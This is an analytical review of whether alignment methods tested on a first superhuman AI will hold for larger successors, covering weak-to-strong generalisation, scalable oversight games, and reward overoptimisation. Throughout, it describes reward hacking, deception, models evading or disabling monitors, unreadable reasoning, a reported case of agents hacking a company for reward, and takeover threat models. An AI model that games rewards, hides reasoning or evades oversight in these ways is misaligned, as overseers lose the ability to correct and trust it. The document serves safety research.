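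The argument rests on a difference between abilities and goals. Many kinds of training all reward accurate reasoning about the world, because mistaken beliefs lead to failure almost everywhere. Nothing comparable pushes a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended, since a good reasoner can pursue almost any goal. Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people evolved tastes for food and sex instead of a desire for descendants. Once they understood enough to invent contraception, they could have sex without having children.

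Evolution is a single case, and it could not foresee anything. Soares accepts that developers have a better chance because they can anticipate problems and adjust training. Some writers claim the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* partly reconciles the two views by noting that they assume different amounts of autonomy and supervision. In a comment, the author adds that optimists argue a robust motivation to be obedient can guide a system in a wide variety of situations, while pessimists question whether the system has that motivation in the first place. Both could be correct as conditional claims. The dispute is then over whether training produces that motivation, and good behaviour in tests is consistent with either answer.

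### Stronger optimisation of a flawed target

Because developers cannot train a system directly on what they want, they train it on a measure, such as a rating or a test score, that usually goes up when the system does what they want. If the evaluator wrongly gives the highest score to one plan in a million and scores the rest correctly, a system that searches through more plans is more likely to find a wrongly scored plan.

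| Plans searched | Chance of finding at least one that fools the evaluator |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The evaluator has the same flaw in each row. Developers who tested the system at 1,000 plans would probably have found nothing wrong, but searching a hundred times as many plans would make the flaw almost a hundred times as likely to matter.

Yudkowsky argues that a system trained on human feedback can get a high reward by doing what its overseers want, but also by deceiving them or taking control of whatever issues the reward. Tools that detect bad intentions have a similar weakness. If developers train a system until the detector stops raising alarms, they select partly for better intentions and partly for bad ones that the detector misses.

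*Returning to ARC*, by Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how the problem could grow. Developers penalise bad behaviour, which may produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid the penalty. If they respond by catching and retraining it, the model has a reason to stop them from catching it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to hack into the AI company Hugging Face for reward. Christiano sees no conceptual difference between a model that does this and one that would try to take over a government, which he describes as smarter and doing more of the same thing.

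### Likely failure and unproven success

These arguments can support two different conclusions. Concluding that alignment methods will probably fail on successors requires evidence about what training produces. The other conclusion, that success on the first system gives developers no reason to expect success on the next, depends only on how informative the tests are.

Suppose developers think their system is equally likely to have learned robust obedience or a shallow form that would fail in a successor, and the system then passes all its tests. How strongly this result supports robust obedience depends on how often a shallowly obedient system would have failed those tests.

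| Chance that a shallow system would fail the tests | Chance that the system is robust after it passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

Passing a test is no evidence of alignment only if a shallowly aligned system would always pass too. That becomes more likely as systems improve, because a system that recognises a test can behave well during it. Christiano writes that AI systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them. Successors could therefore be harder to validate by their behaviour, even if they are no worse aligned.

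Published views on the likelihood of failure differ widely. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, partly because many alignment problems do not appear at safe levels of ability. Aschenbrenner agrees that RLHF will break down but thinks researchers can develop a successor to it. He is encouraged that models often generalise well. For example, training on ratings of English answers also tends to improve a model's behaviour in French and Spanish.

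Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He counts the methods as having broken down if developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of a system without it taking over.

His main reason is that the methods are likely to fail together. He divides most current research into work on how models generalise from training, how to prevent malicious behaviour, and how to detect misalignment. If very capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, for the sake of the reward, then no adjustment to training will fix the problem. Monitoring fails once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI adviser points it out. Detection might keep working for longer, but a developer who detects a problem still needs a way to solve it. A laboratory that uses ten methods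 may therefore have much less protection than it would from ten independent safeguards.

The 20–30% figure is close to Christiano's overall estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, but he calls that partly a coincidence. Developers could badly apply methods that are good enough in principle, or existing methods could break down and researchers could replace them in time. A reader objected that existing methods already fail to make current models do what people intend. Christiano replied that developers have not yet pushed the methods to their limits. He also uses the post to recruit staff for ARC, which is working on an alternative, although he gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals.

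His estimate also covers only the period until AI becomes broadly superhuman. Even if existing methods last that long, which he considers 70–80% likely, they would still have to work on successors with many times more compute.

### Small steps and continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps. If so, an alignment method only has to work on the next systems rather than on arbitrarily capable ones, and developers can test it again as abilities grow and fix what goes wrong.

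The plan can tolerate some surprises if they meet three conditions:

- They are not too large, so a model does not go from unable to do a task to reliable at it in a single jump.
- They are not too frequent, so developers can afford to deal with each one.
- They are not too general, so a sudden gain in one ability leaves the model limited by its others.

The evidence for smooth progress in overall ability is fairly good. DeepMind cites one study that predicted broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted average performance on 17 tasks to within one point, using models with a twentieth of the compute. Performance on individual tasks sometimes leaps suddenly, but DeepMind found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90% accuracy. Its two examples, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and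 GPT-4 on a test of hindsight bias, both followed an increase in training compute of about tenfold or more.

The central projection's 18-fold increase is larger than that, so a developer who trained the successor in one step would have less reason to rely on continuity than one who built and tested systems of several sizes in between.

A more serious difficulty is that a continuous increase in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. For example, four successive models might have a 5%, 15%, 30% and 60% chance of disabling a monitor unnoticed. If each has learned to try only when success is more likely than failure, the first three will comply every time and the fourth will not. Developers who tracked only compliance would get no warning before the fourth model, while those who tracked the ability to evade monitoring would see it rise with each model. Continuity in abilities therefore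 supports DeepMind's proposal to prepare safeguards before a dangerous ability arrives, such as stronger containment before models can copy themselves out, but it gives less reason to expect good behaviour to continue.

Testing in small steps also requires that people can recover from a failure. Yudkowsky's central claim is that at some level of ability they cannot, because an unaligned system would prevent further attempts, so methods have to work on what he calls the "first critical try". Smaller steps make a warning before that point more likely, but they don't guarantee one.

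DeepMind does not assume that progress will take any particular amount of time. If AI systems take over AI research, AI could advance many steps within months. DeepMind expects that AI systems would then have to do most of the safety research too.

### Each generation aligning the next

In 2023, OpenAI proposed building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, running it on vast amounts of compute, and using it to align more capable systems. OpenAI planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether it could detect them. Aschenbrenner describes a similar plan, in which people align somewhat superhuman systems, and millions of copies of those systems then work on aligning the next ones.

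If each generation of AI systems aligns the next, no overseer has to supervise a system far beyond its own ability. The ninth generation might be able to check the tenth, even though people never could. For this to work, people have to align the first generation themselves, and each generation has to be willing and able to align the next. Alignment research must also keep up with research that makes systems more capable. Aschenbrenner worries that it might not, because progress in alignment is harder to measure.

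The strongest objection is that errors can accumulate along the chain. Suppose the first system is aligned, each step to a new generation preserves alignment with probability p, and the steps are independent. After ten steps, the chance that alignment has survived is

p¹⁰

Ten equal steps would divide the central projection's 18-fold increase in compute into increases of about 1.3× each. If each step is 99% reliable and failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%. At 95% reliability per step, it falls to about 60%.

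Smaller steps in compute help only if the risk per step falls faster than the step size, or if developers use the extra pauses to find and correct failures. If doubling the number of steps only halves the risk of each, the overall chance of success barely changes. Ten steps at 95% reliability give about 60%, and so do 20 steps at 97.5%.

Correction can change the result a great deal. Suppose that after each step, developers run a check that catches a failed generation with probability c. If it does, they discard that generation and repeat the step until one passes. The chance that a generation which passes is aligned becomes

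p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

and raising this to the tenth power gives the result for the whole chain.

| Share of failures caught | Alignment survives ten steps, at 99% per step | At 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| 50% | 95% | 77% |
| 80% | 98% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

If each step in a chain succeeds 95% of the time, a check that catches four in five failures makes the chain about as safe as an unchecked chain whose steps succeed 99% of the time. Improving checks may also be easier than making each step more reliable.

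Developers might also find and repair a fault that they missed at first. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of losing alignment if its predecessor was aligned, and a 50% chance of regaining it if its predecessor was not. The chance that the current generation is aligned then settles at about 91% as the chain grows. But this assumes that a faulty generation does no irreparable damage and does not resist repair, which Yudkowsky disputes.

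The chance of success also depends on whether failures at different steps are independent. If the same method either works at every step or fails at all of them, a 95% chance of success per step gives about a 95% chance overall, compared with 60% if the steps are independent. Shared weaknesses are dangerous when they affect the checks. If no available check can detect a fifth of failures, then c, the share of failures caught, cannot exceed 80%. A misaligned generation might also pass on its own fault and report that the next generation is fine, so people would receive the same report whether or not alignment had failed.

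The calculation also treats alignment as something that a system either has or lacks. It may instead consist of many separate habits, and a system that has learned to supervise programmers may be poor at supervising drug designers. Some steps in a real chain would then be much riskier than others, even if compute grew by the same factor each time.

### Methods that use more compute

Another answer is to choose alignment methods that improve with more compute. The compute growth that makes systems harder to supervise would then also improve their supervision.

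*High-Compute Alignment & Control* (Brown, 2025) presents an argument from Brown's colleague Stephen McAleer and says where Brown disagrees. McAleer argues that a little alignment training at the end is not enough for a model that has gone through extensive reinforcement learning, because the model may learn to distinguish the alignment exercises from its other work and behave well only in the exercises. He proposes making alignment part of the large-scale training.

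One approach trains one model to cheat on tasks without being noticed and a second, the grader, to tell cheating from honest work. Each improvement in one forces the other to improve, so extra compute should produce a grader that is harder to fool. Developers then use the grader to train and monitor their main system.

Other versions come under scalable oversight, in which AI systems help weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger ones. In debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, with the aim of making a false answer harder to defend as the debate continues. In critique, one model looks for faults in another's work. Aschenbrenner imagines a reviewer who could never find a bug alone in a million lines of code, but can confirm it once an assistant points to line 394,894. He expects such help to be effective for larger amounts of familiar work, but is less hopeful about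 unfamiliar ideas, such as quantum physics invented by a system whose supervisors know only Newtonian physics.

Alignment methods that rely on supervision keep pace with larger systems only if more compute improves supervision as quickly as it improves the ability to evade it. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute makes a system's deceptions twice as hard to detect and makes the grader 1.8 times as good at detecting them. After a hundredfold increase, the deceptions are 4 times as hard to detect but the grader is only 3.2 times as good, so it has lost about a fifth of its strength relative to the system.

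Supervision would also take compute. Aschenbrenner thinks companies might need to use as much compute to monitor models as to run them, far more than the 2–4% of company compute in Dean's forecast. Brown, who is more optimistic on this point than McAleer, thinks smaller models may be able to monitor larger ones because monitoring is the easier task.

Brown himself gives the most important objection to the trained grader. To train it, developers need to know in each case whether the other model cheated. They can know this for a programming task with reliable tests, but not for a long-term business plan or a new theory of alignment. More compute could make the grader excellent where the right answers are known, but developers would still have to hope that its skill transfers to cases where they aren't. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) studies a related question by having small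 models supervise large ones.

### Size and change of design

A count of FLOP measures how much larger a successor is, but two systems with the same compute can differ more than two whose compute differs by a factor of 100. For example, the first superhuman system might write out its reasoning in English, and its developers might use a monitor to read it. A successor with 100 times the compute but the same design and training may be better at hiding things, but the monitor would still have text to read. The monitor would be useless from the first day if a successor with no more compute than the original reasoned in internal numerical states, which are more efficient. Aschenbrenner expects a change of this kind by the end of a rapid acceleration in AI research.

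Experience so far suggests that increasing a model's size can be fairly harmless by itself. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* considers the risk that pre-training alone might produce a coherent misaligned system. Its author and colleagues argued in 2023 that training a model only to predict should yield a predictor, not an agent with goals. That has remained true through substantial scaling, and the author has lowered the estimated risk from 5–10% to 1–5%. Most of the worry now concerns reinforcement learning, which is a change in training rather than size.

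McAleer and Brown disagree about whether reinforcement learning poses a new problem. McAleer thinks models trained with a lot of it are more goal-directed and harder to align than earlier ones, so the old understanding no longer applies. Brown agrees that these models are more capable but thinks problems such as cheating for reward are amplified versions of existing ones. Methods that work on today's models have a better chance of working on larger ones if Brown is right, whereas McAleer's view implies that developers may already have made one fundamental change in design and could make another.

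DeepMind accepts that a radically different training technique could cause a jump in ability, though it thinks this is unlikely. Such a technique might follow its own smooth trend but start well above the old one, so predictions from the old trend would be too low.

Christiano expects AI designs to change less between now and broadly superhuman AI than they did in the past ten years. In 2016 he described how powerful AI might work, with large neural networks, memory, attention and reinforcement learning, and he thinks the description fits the systems of 2026. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to compress a decade of advances into less than a year and to produce systems with quite different designs. The two forecasts are compatible because Christiano's covers the time before broadly superhuman AI, and most of the changes Aschenbrenner expects come once AI systems do the research.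 The first superhuman system might therefore closely resemble today's models but have successors with quite different designs.

Even without such an acceleration, successors would differ in more than size, because better algorithms and data could add more effective compute than extra chips do. Many of those improvements may not affect alignment, and some could help. Aschenbrenner suggests that developers keep reasoning legible, avoid training systems against their own monitors, and delay long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards only final results, as long as possible. A developer who followed that advice could build a much larger successor that keeps the features existing alignment methods depend on, but would have to give up some efficiency gains.

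## Experiments on alignment across gaps in compute

Researchers cannot yet observe people supervising a system far more capable than they are, so they have a weak AI model supervise a stronger one instead. OpenAI's 2023 study of weak-to-strong generalisation covers the widest range, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

### Small models that teach larger ones

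OpenAI first trained a small model on the correct answers to a task. This supervisor then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling, the best score it could reach. The result is a fraction:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

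If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | With a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rewarding confidence |
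| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% across small gaps | Falls | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays poor | Extra training without labels |

The last task matters most for alignment, because RLHF relies on a reward model that predicts people's preferences. Results were also worst on this task, and OpenAI concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

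On the language benchmarks, a small change to training rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. A large pre-trained model can often already do a task, so the supervisor only has to indicate which task to do.

OpenAI also tried a chain of models in which each one labels data for the next. With two intermediate models, this helped considerably in chess, where one large step had worked badly. It helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all on preferences, the task closest to alignment. The experiments therefore give limited support to the idea that each generation can align the next.

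Across wide gaps, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language benchmarks and 5 on preferences, but identifying the peak requires knowing the correct answers. Larger students copied the mistakes less than smaller ones, contrary to what Yudkowsky's argument implies.

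That result may not carry over to human supervisors. OpenAI notes that a large model may have difficulty imitating a small model's errors, whereas superhuman models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. The students' pre-training data also included human-level text about these tasks, which could make their abilities unusually easy to bring out. Finally, the experiment measures whether poor labels can draw out a model's knowledge when the model has no reason to resist, and a system that hides its knowledge would be a much harder case.

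### What later studies found

EleutherAI, a group that works on open models, repeated the experiment on 21 language datasets with Qwen1.5 0.5B (0.5 billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (8 billion) as the student. Students again outperformed their supervisors, but most attempts to improve the method failed. Only a version of the confidence reward showed signs of helping consistently.

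Other studies tried different gaps between supervisor and student. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined several weak models into a better supervisor. In one pairing of neighbouring sizes of GPT-2, the student exceeded its supposed ceiling. But when the smallest GPT-2 supervised much larger models on questions harder than those it had learned from, making the supervisor more accurate did not improve the students. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) similarly found that a 7B student gained more from a 7B supervisor than from a 1.5B one.

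*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It attributes this gain to differences in the two models' knowledge. If so, a student gains less from a supervisor with the same gaps in knowledge, even if their overall scores differ. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), adds that the supervisor's quality limits the result and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

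In April 2026, AI systems did this kind of research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which a 0.5B model supervised a 4B one. Human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that AI agents which proposed ideas and ran their own experiments did better. The news article *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that the agents recovered 97%, after 800 hours of work that cost $18,000.

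This suggests that more effort could have closed part of the remaining gap in the 2023 experiments. But the student had only eight times as many parameters as its supervisor, and researchers can calculate the share of the gap recovered only if they know the correct answers. With a real successor, neither people nor automated researchers would have that score to guide them.

### Oversight as a contest

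Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study supervision of a system that tries to defeat it. They set up games between an overseer and an adversary and rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

overseer's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its adversary has a 50% chance of winning. That chance falls to 36% if the adversary is 100 points ahead, 24% at 200 points, and 9% at 400.

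Each model has a general rating and separate ratings for its skill as an overseer and as an adversary in each game. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues assume that skill in a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability until it levels off. They first checked this pattern on a simple counting game, then tested up to 14 models on four games that resemble oversight.

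| Game | Overseer's task | What greater general ability does | Overseer's success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Helps the judge, barely affects the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer finds a flaw hidden in a program | Helps both sides, adversaries more | 10.0% |
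| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | Helps the monitor, barely affects the AI | 9.4% |

Debate looks best at 51.7%, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger adversaries won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those written by weaker models.

The success rates in the table are extrapolations, because no two models had general ratings 400 points apart. The ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points.

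### Oversight in several steps

The rates in the table already assume the best number of steps. Engels and colleagues also apply their ratings to a chain in which each generation oversees the next. If general ability helps both sides equally, the chance that all n steps succeed is

(1 ÷ (1 + 10^((gap ÷ n − a) ÷ 400)))ⁿ

where a is the overseer's advantage in the game when both players have the same general ability. For a general gap of 400 points, this gives:

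| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 300 points | 36% | 41% | 33% |
| 600 points | 76% | 83% | 80% |

Intermediate models therefore help only if the game already favours the overseer, and adding too many makes failure more likely. Even with a 600-point advantage and tiny steps, each step would fail about 3% of the time. This is partly because the analysis treats every step as a new contest against an adversary. A successor that barely differs from an aligned predecessor might not be an adversary.

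To apply the model to successors, we need to know how many rating points extra compute is worth. We can estimate this roughly from two pairs of models in the study. Llama 3 70B rates 55 points above Llama 3 8B, and Gemma 2 27B rates 28 points above Gemma 2 9B. Both differences work out to almost 60 points for each tenfold increase in size. If training compute differed by the same factor as size within each pair, the central projection's 18-fold increase in compute would be worth about 73 points. Adding algorithms that improve 3× a year brings the total increase to 2.7 orders of magnitude, or about 158 points.

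| Increase over the first superhuman system | General gap | Success with no advantage | Success with a 300-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18× training compute | 73 points | 40% | 79% |
| 2.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute | 158 points | 29% | 69% |

These figures assume a single step in which the first system oversees its successor. They illustrate how the model works but are too uncertain to use as a forecast. In particular, Arena voters can reward only the abilities they notice, so the scale may understate differences between systems that are both more capable than the voters.

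The games are also far simpler than real oversight. The adversaries were ordinary models that the researchers had told to deceive, and the debate game assumes the debaters oppose each other instead of colluding against the judge. There is little experience outside the laboratory to compare the results with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier company using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

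### How far developers can push a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a flawed reward model before its answers get worse. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its ratings the gold score. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the results to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the language model's gold score.

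One method of optimisation is to generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. For this method, the gold score follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions), and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, so pushing twice as far as the best point loses the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits newer methods that do without a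 separate reward model.

Training against larger reward models produced higher gold scores, and the improvement with size was smooth enough to predict. A 1.2B and a 6B language model were also trained against the same reward model, which is closer to a successor working under an old supervisor. The larger model gained less from this training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and it exploited the reward model's errors by about the same amount. This is mildly reassuring, although the two models differed only fivefold in size and neither was close to superhuman.

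Feedback may be a tighter limit than size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70B model as the gold standard, smaller reward models of 0.6B to 4B, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the improvement over the original model is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the developer lets the model move, measured as KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Doubling the improvement requires log M to grow fourfold, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. A laboratory with 18 times as much compute could optimise much harder, but it could not buy human judgements on that scale.

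Size also predicts a reward model's performance less reliably when the models come from different developers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, from 0.6B to 20B parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other was designed to trick the reward model. On average they preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time, and the 20B model did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories.

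### Misbehaviour at different sizes

Several recent studies train or test models of different sizes in the same way and measure how often they misbehave. In some of the results, larger models misbehave less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on questions about images and found that the rate of reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers did not intend) fell from 42.6% at 2B parameters to 19.1% at 8B and 18.3% at 32B. A better reward reduced the 32B rate to 11.9%. Most of the improvement from size came between 2B and 8B, so a much larger model might not do much better.

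*SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable coding agents hacked their rewards less, but that hacking increased with the length of the task. The largest gap on the benchmark's measure of hacking was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. Developers would presumably give a successor longer tasks than they gave its predecessor, which could cancel the benefit of its greater ability.

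*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that model size made almost no difference to reward hacking when 7B, 14B and 32B models were trained on medical questions with a weak AI grader. At the start, about 39% of each model's newly gained points were undeserved, and that share rose by roughly 25 percentage points in all three.

Other failures get worse with size. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measured the effect in 13 models and found a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. The largest model, with 671B parameters, changed most, and the smallest hardly changed. The correlation depends mainly on the few models above 200B, and one 20B model became slightly better aligned.

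*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own answers to harmful requests, generated with an innocuous cue in the prompt. Among models from 0.6B to 32B parameters, the larger ones lost more of their alignment, partly because the smaller ones already complied with more harmful requests before this training.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) provides the most direct support for the fifth premise. It tested methods that train a model on a selection of its own answers, using models in which faults had been deliberately planted. For models of 7B to 20B, the training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70B it did so in none, and reward hacking rose by 23% on average. A developer who validated the method on the smaller models and then applied it to the larger one would have made that model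 worse. However, each fault was tested in only ten runs at 70B, and the training reduced two other faults at that size.

A larger model can be more or less safe than a smaller one, depending on the model family. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave agents performance targets that they could reach by breaking rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was unsafe in 12.5% of the cases that the 20B version had handled safely. It explored its environment more deeply, read the source code of its tools and exploited what it found. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one was not, and the reverse was true in only 1.2%. Greater ability seems to have made gpt-oss better at chasing targets and Qwen3.6 better at recognising limits, probably because their developers trained them differently.

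### Consistent errors and random ones

A model that pursues the wrong goal fails in the same way each time, while a confused one fails differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by asking a model the same question at least 30 times:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the random part. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has only bias, while one whose wrong answers scatter has mostly variance.

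As Qwen3 models grew to 32B, their remaining errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, errors stayed equally random or became more random, though this trend is noisy. In every setting, errors were more random when models reasoned for longer. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect very capable systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they steadily pursue a wrong goal. That would make repeated tests more informative, because a system that fails at random cannot hold back its failures until testing is over. But most of the tasks had known answers and gave the models nothing to gain by deceiving anyone, so the experiments provide little evidence about a system with a goal that deception would serve.

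Evidence is also mixed on whether larger models are better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of 15 models, from 0.27B to 70B parameters, and reported a steady rise with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found no general rise with size within model families. In two of its three families, the signal was uneven or weaker in larger models. The steady rise in the first study may therefore reflect differences between families as much as size.

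### From one frontier model to the next

Frontier models in 2026 provide evidence at a much higher level of ability. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI warned of a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought when it released the model in September. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and monitorability means how much evidence of misbehaviour that reasoning contains. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* says OpenAI tested monitorability under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones that encouraged the model to evade its monitors.

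OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, so one of the main ways to check the model's behaviour had become less reliable. But it found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and it found that Astra was less likely to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Extra compute may have had little to do with the change. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers several times. The safety experts it quoted worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute or a comparison with a similar model of the older design, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change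 came from design, training or size.

In an assessment after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning had decreased across successive Claude models. It suspects that changes to reinforcement learning and alignment training caused the decrease. But its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests that target the behaviour directly.

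In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether automated researchers could fix such problems. It gave Claude ten common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and reports that Claude found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best fixes also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

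Anthropic then applied the fixes to larger models than those Claude had used to develop them. The fixes remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large, though Anthropic's technical post gives 4.5 times for the best method. This is the closest work from a frontier laboratory to a test of the fifth premise, because the method stayed the same while the model grew. However, the failures were common and measurable, and the result does not cover problems that first appear in the larger model.

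A controlled test would vary compute and keep the data, design and training methods the same. Companies change all of these between releases, and add new safety training to address problems in the previous model. Comparisons between releases, such as Astra and Sol, therefore cannot isolate the effect of compute. They are still relevant because successors will also differ from the first superhuman system in many ways.

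### Tested and projected ranges

The next table compares the ranges in the main experiments with those projected for successors. Most studies report model size, which converts only roughly to training compute. Under the 6ND rule, compute rises in proportion to size if the amount of training text stays fixed. If the text grows in the same proportion as the model, compute rises with the square of size, so a model 4.7 times as large would take about 22 times the compute.

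| Experiment or projection | What varies | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalisation (OpenAI) | Pre-training compute | 10 million | 7 |
| Overoptimisation (Gao and colleagues) | Size of reward model | 1,000 | 3 |
| Overoptimisation (Gao and colleagues) | Size of supervised model | 5 | 0.7 |
| Emergent misalignment (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*) | Model size | About 170 | 2.2 |
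| Self-distillation (*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*) | Model size | 53 | 1.7 |
| Consistency training (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*) | Model size | Up to 10 | Up to 1 |
| Fixes by AI researchers (Anthropic) | Model size | Up to 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Near successors | Training compute | 10 to 90 | 1 to 2 |
| Near successors, with better algorithms | Effective compute | About 270 to 90,000 | 2.4 to 5 |

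Several experiments span a range as wide as the projected growth in training compute. Even Anthropic's 4.7-fold difference in model size could match the central projection's 18-fold increase if the larger model also learned from proportionally more text. Only the 2023 experiment spans the full projected growth in effective compute, and it recovered about a tenth of the performance gap on preferences.

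But the experiments cover these ranges at much lower levels of compute. The largest model in OpenAI's study was GPT-4. In the central projection, the first superhuman system takes about 1,300 times as much training compute as GPT-4, and its successor takes 23,000 times as much as GPT-4. Many of the newer studies use models no larger than 32 billion parameters. By the 6ND rule, training a model of that size on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's total.

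Research on emergent misalignment shows that experiments can mislead if they stop at too small a model size. The effect became pronounced only above 200B parameters, and an earlier study of models between 1B and 32B had found no significant relationship between size and emergent misalignment. That study's range spans one and a half orders of magnitude in size, about as wide as the projected increase in training compute for a successor.

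## How often alignment methods would need retesting

Since some failures appear only in larger models, one precaution is to test alignment methods again each time systems have grown by a set factor. If that factor is k and compute grows by a factor g each year, then

years between tests = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

For a fourfold step at 5× a year, this gives 1.39 ÷ 1.61, or 0.86 years, which is about ten months.

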